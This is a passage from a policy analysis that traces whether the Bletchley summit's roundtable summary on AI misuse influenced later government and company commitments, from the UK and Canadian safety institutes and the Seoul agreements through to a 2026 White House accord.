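It is less clear whether the attackers are the unskilled people the summary was about. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Some of the rise may also be because these attacks are easy to notice, since the frameworks generate a lot of suspicious traffic. The NCSC warned that future versions may be harder to detect.

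Harm need not grow as fast as attacks do. The agency believes that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and AI is also helping software makers fix flaws faster. But David Chismon, one of the specialists behind the November report, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

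## Did the summary shape later government and company commitments?

No known government or company commitment cites the misuse summary as a reason for acting. The UK's Chair's Summary of 2 November 2023 mentions it only in a footnote that covers all eight roundtables. Much of what readers might credit to the roundtable existed before it met, and the governments that acted later usually credited the Bletchley Declaration.

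Three questions help show whether the summary influenced a commitment: does the commitment cite the summary, does it repeat something specific from it, such as the claim that GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier", and had someone planned it before 1 November 2023? None of these is conclusive, because officials borrow without citing, two texts can both draw on a third, and a plan made in October can still change in November. The table applies the questions to the main commitments, including the two agreements from the May 2024 follow-up summit in Seoul and the accord six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

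| Commitment | Cites the misuse summary? | Repeats its specific content? | Planned before 1 November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs' promise of model access, summer 2023 | No; it came first | Joint testing | Yes |
| Seven companies' safety policies, 27 October 2023 | No; they came first | Safeguards | Yes, already published |
| UK AI Safety Institute | None known | Joint testing | Yes, already announced |
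| Safety testing statement, 2 November 2023 | No | Joint testing, but not weapons or cyberattacks | The session, yes; the exact terms, unclear |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No | Misuse, in one clause | Partly, through the October policies |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks | No sign of it |
| Canada's institute, November 2024 | No | Cyber misuse; biological weapons only in briefing notes | Under consideration by 2 November |
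| White House accord, September 2026 | None known | Outside checks on companies | No |

None of the documents from 2023 and 2024 repeats the summary's most distinctive sentence, the claim about GPT-4. The direct references outside government come from commentators. Besides Ana Valdivia at Oxford, two law firms described the roundtable. Sidley's *‘World-First’ Agreement on AI Reached* (2023) and Mishcon de Reya's *The AI Safety Summit is over* each include a short paraphrase of it. The latter overstates the text's standing by presenting the summit's proposals as actions "deemed necessary by the delegates". Other citations may well exist, but law firms' briefings to clients do not show that the summary shaped policy.

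### What was already under way

The UK had been arranging to test companies' models for months before the summary called for governments and companies to work together "especially on testing". Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the three leading AI labs had agreed over the summer to give the government's taskforce access to their models. The detailed contracts were still being negotiated in November because they raised commercial and security problems for both sides. One term allowed British testers to use a model without the company keeping their inputs for a future version. The UK had not asked for the models' trained parameters. Clifford said testers need a model in the form the public will get, so they should test a chatbot as a chatbot but an open-weight model in full.

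Company policies also predated the summary. On 27 October, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their AI safety policies, and the UK published a guide to good practice. Anthropic's policy, which dated from September, already set a capability threshold for misuse by comparison with search engines and textbooks. This threshold was more exact than anything in the misuse summary.

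The UK institute's creation and funding did not depend on what delegates said on 1 November. Rishi Sunak had announced the institute before the summit and was seeking Canada's support for it, Hemmadi reported at the time. The UK government's write-up of Roundtable 5 calls the British and American institutes "recently announced". Besides the commercial pressure that Clifford described, Emran Mian gave MPs two reasons for creating the British one: companies should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing was too young to leave to them. The government had committed £100 million up to the end of the next financial year and promised to keep funding at that level until the end of the decade.

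Similar language was also in circulation before the summit. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and Clifford saw in it "a very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks" to the UK's. So when a later document mentions misuse, biological weapons and cyberattacks together, the resemblance is weak evidence that the summary influenced it, because its drafters could have found that list in many places.

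### The two documents of 2 November

The UK government's Chair's Summary is the only official document known to cite the misuse text. It says that the key themes from day one "were collated and published on 1 November" and cites the page in a footnote. Its last section invites all parties to build on the Declaration, the Chair's Summary and "the further details shared of the discussions held", which probably include the roundtable summaries. This invitation is the closest thing to an official request to act on the roundtable summaries.

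Ministers did not obviously take up the invitation that day. The UK government's summaries of their roundtables cover disinformation, deepfakes, elections and the benefits of AI, but do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The safety testing statement can more plausibly be traced to the roundtable, since it turned a general call for joint testing into a plan with named participants. These were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford counted nine companies, presumably treating the two Google names as one.) Under the UK government's statement, developers and governments share responsibility for testing, which should take place before and after release. Governments would build their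 own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and share results with other countries where safe.

The statement does not set a schedule or list dangerous abilities to test for. It mentions "national security, safety and societal risks" but does not name biology or cyber. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in it "to provide access" for tests of extreme national security risks, but the word "access" does not appear in the text. The Chair's Summary comes closer to his description. It says that the companies would support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models" and that the UK welcomed their commitments to work with its institute on testing before release.

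The roundtable is unlikely to have caused any of this. Clifford said the organisers had always intended to hold the session, and the UK had listed the evaluation of model capabilities among the summit's objectives on 4 September. Officials could hardly have drafted a plan and cleared it with eleven governments and nine companies overnight. The statement describes the plan as building on the Declaration. At most, the discussion on day one may have made some participants more willing to sign.

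### The institute after Bletchley

The UK's first milestone for its institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The institute met the broader aim. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They also count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, so the UK has also kept its promise to help partners build their own capacity.

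In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute's public mandate closer to the misuse summary's list than it was in 2023, when the Chair's Summary included "social harms including bias and misinformation" in the institute's remit. But the change came fifteen months later, under different ministers, and the taskforce that preceded the institute had been researching biological and cyber misuse since before the summit. A change in political priorities explains the new name better than a delayed response to Roundtable 1 does.

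### Thresholds at Seoul

The misuse summary most obviously lacked risk thresholds, which companies promised to set at the Seoul summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to define the point at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they reduced them. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, includes "foreseeable use and misuse" among the things a risk assessment should cover, but does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks by a model's users.

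These thresholds come more directly from the companies' October policies, Roundtable 5, whose agenda included "defining risk thresholds", and the suggestion of "gates" in the Chair's Summary. The UK government's press release for the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, credits the agreements with companies at Bletchley, along with American voluntary commitments and a G7 code of conduct. It uses the phrase "bad actors", but the UK had already used that phrase in its introduction to the Bletchley summit, before the roundtable met.

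Companies largely kept the promise to publish, though not all on time. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published frameworks with thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, links to others from Amazon, IBM and Samsung. It also links to xAI's, which was still marked as a draft and dated 20 February 2025, nine days after the French summit ended. METR found that conditions for halting development were a common element of these policies.

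It is harder to say whether a company would stop. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and the commitments let it change its approach if it publicly explains why. Anthropic, for example, updated its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. A revision may well improve a threshold, but a company could also use one to weaken its promise not to deploy.

A day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the company commitments. The statement is the closest match in substance to the misuse summary. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it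 could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

The summary treats any help to attackers as part of the danger, while the Seoul ministers were trying to define the point at which help becomes severe. Their wording more likely comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 than from Roundtable 1. The same paragraph cites the resolution, which has dealt since 2004 with non-state actors, weapons of mass destruction and "their means of delivery", a phrase that the Seoul text nearly reproduces. The ministers also left out cyberattacks, the summary's first example.

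The countries' main promise remains vague. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, but the text contains only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the French summit. According to the OECD, it and the AI Security Institute then organised a discussion there between AI companies, outside experts and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The discussion was useful groundwork, but it did not amount to governments adopting a threshold.

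### Canada's institute

If the misuse roundtable had a direct effect anywhere, it was most likely in Canada, because François-Philippe Champagne chaired the session and then set up an institute. The day after the roundtable, Hemmadi asked him whether Canada would follow Britain and America in creating one. "We're looking into that", he answered. He called it a very interesting concept and said he liked the American and British institutes. He also mentioned that Elon Musk and others had talked about outside experts who could certify systems.

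So the summit probably influenced him, and perhaps the misuse session in particular, but he cited the two existing institutes as his examples. In April 2024, Canada budgeted $50 million over five years for AI safety, and it launched its own institute that November.

The official documents consistently credit the Declaration. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which Champagne and Michelle Donelan confirmed, describes the two countries' cooperation as building on it. So does its launch announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The announcement lists misuse in disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference, but not in weapons. Brooks (2024) goes further and calls the investment in safety "a central tenet" of the Declaration in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*,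 a notice from the research organisation that runs part of the programme.

Two briefing notes for ministers facing questions in Parliament are the most revealing. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), written for Champagne himself, officials credited the Declaration with drawing attention to misuse in "disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches, and even bioweapon development". They kept nearly the same sentence in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), written for his successor on AI, Evan Solomon. (The later note has a 2026 reference number and describes events of November 2025, although its official date is that September.)

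The list includes disinformation, which appears in the Declaration but not in the misuse summary. The word "bioweapon" fits the summary slightly better, since the Declaration refers only to biotechnology, but people often read the Declaration as covering bioweapons. Clifford, for example, told MPs that it covered whether AI could help a terrorist build one. The simplest explanation is that Canadian officials worked from the Declaration, which their government had signed, even when briefing the man who had chaired the roundtable.

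The institute's projects do not follow the summary closely either. Projects in the later note include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, risks from autonomous agents and synthetic evidence in the courts, but none on biological weapons. Canada also joined Britain and others in testing models in several languages, a modest example of the shared testing that governments planned at Bletchley.

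### Rules with legal force

Binding rules now cover some of the same risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess, among other risks, whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with such weapons and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This cyberattack category is narrower than the risk described in the summary, that a person could use AI to attack.

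Both laws put voluntary commitments on a legal footing, which several participants at Bletchley recommended, according to the Chair's Summary. But the EU was already negotiating its act in November 2023, and Clifford told MPs that legislators were still debating how to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. Almost any law would satisfy the misuse summary's own request for unspecified "government action", so that request is nearly useless as evidence of influence.

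In the UK, by contrast, Mian told MPs that an AI bill was unnecessary because regulators had not shown that they lacked powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that three years later, the AI Security Institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

### Late 2026

Clifford had warned that companies could walk away from the testing agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

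The pressure came at least partly from Washington. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed that decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The United States had taken part in the 2023 testing plan, so it had asked companies to stop cooperating with another participating government.

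Whether anyone broke a promise depends on how one reads the 2023 documents. They covered "the next generation" of models, meaning those of 2024, and gave each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country. Read strictly, the commitment had expired. But the UK had presented it as the start of lasting cooperation, and on that reading the companies and the US government departed from it, though only for a few weeks. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

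American policy had meanwhile turned to company self-governance. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it a continuation of self-regulation.

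The original accord had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines are firmer than anything in the misuse summary, and outsiders can check at least whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose and pay them, so Mian's worry about companies assessing themselves also applies here, in a milder form.
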